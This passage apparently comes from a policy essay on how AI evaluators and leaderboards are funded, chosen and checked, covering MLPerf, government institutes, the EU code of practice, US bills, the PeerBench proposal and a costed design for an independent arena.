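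A common fund would weaken the link between any one lab and its evaluator, as central payment did in the Gujarat audits. But the Gujarat plants didn't run the pool that paid their auditors. If the Frontier Model Forum ran the labs' fund, they could still choose evaluators they were comfortable with, or shrink the fund after an unwelcome report. The Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the labs.

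MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI computing. Companies run the tests themselves and submit the results, which their competitors review before publication. Competitors have the skill and motive to find one another's mistakes, but they have less reason to object to a test that makes them all look good. MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark with five grades from poor to excellent. Buyers can't use these grades to choose between two systems that received the same one.

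Government institutes don't depend on labs' fees. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes nine countries and the European Union, and in July it issued guidance for third-party evaluators. The American standards agency, NIST, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian officials ask evaluators to publish enough information for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, to repeat it.

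Public institutes are short of resources too. Participants in a discussion reported by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, stressed that evaluators have limited money, people and time. Some public testing already relies on private grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that the British and American institutes used benchmarks it had funded to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

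Speed matters as well as money. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a public body that took a year to approve a new test could easily publish it too late. Governments are therefore better placed to check other evaluators' methods or pay for repeat tests than to run the main ranking of new models.

Any system that assigns evaluators also needs enough people with the right skills. Italy's audit lottery drew on a large pool of accountants, but few teams can judge whether a leading model deceives its developers, and many of their members know people at the labs. Far more statisticians could check an arena's calculations, so assignment would be easier for rankings than for safety. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face makes a related point in EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

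The next table applies the first four questions to six arrangements. PeerBench, in the last row, is a proposal with a working prototype.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who can hold back findings? | Who can re-check them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free model use | Anthropic | Anthropic, through redactions | No outsider can check the redacted evidence |
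| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce's funders; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves staff | OpenAI, through redactions and a bar on internal-only results | A board committee sees the full findings |
| MLPerf | Members of MLCommons | Companies decide whether to submit | A company can withdraw its result before publication | Competitors |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Governments | Governments, and labs where access depends on an agreement | Other institutes, if they have the same access |
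| Arena | Labs and other businesses | Arena ranks public models without labs' permission | Labs keep their private scores | Anyone, but only with part of the votes |
| PeerBench | Participants' deposits, and possibly fees or public money | A server assigns reviewers at random | Contributors keep tests secret until they retire | Anyone, after a test retires |

The fifth question has the same answer in every row because none of these arrangements is known to require the evaluator to show that its scores still separate strong systems from weak ones. An evaluator could meet every condition on money, access and publication while running a test on which all the leading models tie.

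### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. A 2025 code of practice, which labs can choose to sign, explains how to comply. MINT Research reports that signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

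Under the code, the lab appoints the outside evaluator itself. The code also excuses a lab from appointing one if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, or if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. These exceptions are practical while few teams have the skills, but they give a lab some room to avoid a demanding evaluator. The duty concerns serious risks to society, so it doesn't cover a commercial ranking of chatbots.

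Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
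- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would change the evaluator's position most, because a lab couldn't dismiss a government evaluator the way it could end a voluntary pilot. But the evaluators would depend on whichever government was in power for their budget and instructions. As Transformer describes them, the proposals are about dangerous models, so leaderboard operators could still rank products by any method they chose.

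### A supervised exam for AI models

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a different way to rank models. They compare today's benchmarks to an exam that candidates can see in advance, sit as often as they like and mark themselves. They want something closer to a supervised university entrance test, with secret questions, identical conditions and a community of contributors in place of a single host. Their prototype, PeerBench, works in five steps:

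1. A contributor writes a secret test and a program to mark it. The system records a digital fingerprint of both, which would expose any later change.
2. Every registered model answers the test once.
3. At least three reviewers, whom the system assigns at random, rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The system gives the test a weight based on its quality and its contributor's reputation. A model's score is the weighted average of its results.
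5. The platform eventually retires the test, publishes it with the models' answers, and never uses it to score a model again.

Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit, which they could lose for submitting malicious tests or repeatedly reviewing badly. Honest participants would receive rewards from forfeited deposits and perhaps from labs' testing fees. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit could host the service, with modest submission fees and public money to help academics take part.

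The suggested weight is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

where q is the reviewers' average rating, weighted by their own reputations, and ρ is the contributor's reputation. Good reviews should matter most, but reputation can nearly replace them. A test with a rating of 1 from someone with no reputation gets a weight of 0.7. A test with a rating of 0 gets 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and a rule that gave no weight to any test rated 0 or below would fix this fault.

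The reward for reviewers is harder to fix. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus, and reviewers can see earlier ratings, so the safest way to build a reputation is to copy those ratings. A reviewer who noticed a serious flaw that everyone else had missed would lose reputation for reporting it. Hiding the ratings until everyone has submitted would make copying harder, though reviewers could still try to guess the majority view.

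The prototype also keeps its questions less secret than intended. The ideal version would run models inside a sealed environment, but the prototype sends questions to models on outside servers, so a lab could save the questions and train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a new model's first score may benefit from this, and expect the advantage to disappear once the old questions are retired. But labs now release models so often that buyers may remember only the first score.

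PeerBench could prevent this by testing all models at the same time on new questions. Labs would then have to wait for the next exam, contributors would have to keep supplying new tests, and scores from different dates would be harder to compare. The prototype prioritizes immediate scores instead. Keeping benchmarks private doesn't guarantee a better ranking. When Dave and colleagues simulated a move from public to private benchmarks, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few.

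The weight formula does not account for whether a test separates models. If reviewers admire a test that every model passes, it keeps its full weight and moves all the scores closer together. Rewarding contributors for tests on which models differ would address this, but it would also encourage questions that trip up one particular model. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, for a similar reason. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which unfairly penalised those five against any new model. Evaluators should therefore have to report how well their scores separate systems, but should not earn more when the gaps are wide.

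### An illustrative arena

To illustrate how several of these protections could work together, suppose a commercial arena ranks models from 20 labs and earns $100 million a year from testing. The costs in this example are assumptions.

A separate ranking body would control the public leaderboard, including its formula, how it shows ties and when it retires old models. Its board would have no members from labs or their investors. The evaluation company would keep the website and sell private tests, but it couldn't change a public score or delay a new method. With eight staff at $250,000 each, the body would cost $2 million a year.

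The company would publish a list of its customers every three months, showing roughly how much each had spent. Auditors could then check whether paying labs got better treatment. Some labs might object because the list would reveal how much they test. If a customer worth $5 million left, the lost revenue would be the largest direct cost of publishing the list.

Each lab could test up to three private versions of a model per release, with 3,000 votes for each. The best of three equally strong versions would score about 5 points too high through luck, compared with 13 points for the best of 27. The public score would use only votes cast after the lab chooses a version, which would remove the remaining error. You-Rank-We-Rank could deal with public copies. If private tests of unreleased versions bring in $30 million and the limit halves that revenue, the arena would lose $15 million.

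Finally, an outside team would re-analyse the complete votes every year inside a secure enclave. The team would be drawn at random from qualified university groups with no current funding from a ranked lab. Three analysts and their computing might cost $1 million. They would recalculate the ranking, look for signs of favouritism, and report how many pairs of leading models the votes could separate. Among 20 equally good models, testing all 190 pairs at the usual 95% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average, so the team would need a stricter test for each pair.

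| Part of the design | Assumed yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking body | $2 million | It depends on the company for money, data and software |
| Published customer list | $5 million in lost business | Small favours are hard to detect among 20 labs |
| Equal test limits | $15 million in lost business | Labs can test elsewhere, or release weaker models |
| Outside re-analysis | $1 million | It can't show whether voters chose the better answer |

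The ranking body would be less independent if the company could cut its budget each year, because the board would know that an unpopular decision might lead to a cut. An endowment would be safer. At a yearly withdrawal of 4%, one that funded both the ranking body and the re-analysis would need to be $75 million, more than a third of what Arena raised in October 2026. A contract that fixed the budget for five years would be cheaper, but the board would face the same pressure at each renewal.

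Auditors could use the customer list to detect large favours more easily than small ones. Suppose ten labs are customers and ten aren't, and the wait for a test typically varies by about five days from one lab to another. An auditor could rule out chance at the usual 95% level only if the two groups' average waits differed by nearly five days. Customers are also likely to be larger and to release more models, so even a clear difference might not be due to favouritism.

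Test limits would have a disadvantage for users as well as for the arena. If the true strengths of a lab's versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 27 is on average about 22 points stronger than the best-scoring of three. A lab that obeyed the limit and did no other testing would therefore give its customers a worse model. In practice, the lab would probably pay people elsewhere to compare the remaining versions. Richer labs can do this more easily, so they would then still have an advantage even though the arena treated all labs equally.

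Re-analysis leaves less unchecked. To protect visitors' privacy, the team might receive the votes, the model names and measures of answer style, but not the conversations. The team could recalculate the ratings from this data. To check whether the arena had discarded suspicious votes fairly, it would also need to read a sample of the conversations, under the same confidentiality rules as the arena's staff.

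On these assumptions, the whole design would cost $23 million, almost a quarter of the arena's revenue. The test limits would account for about two-thirds of that cost. The ranking body and the re-analysis would take only 3% of revenue, so an arena could afford them without a change in the law. It would be much less likely to accept the test limits unless its rivals had to accept them too.
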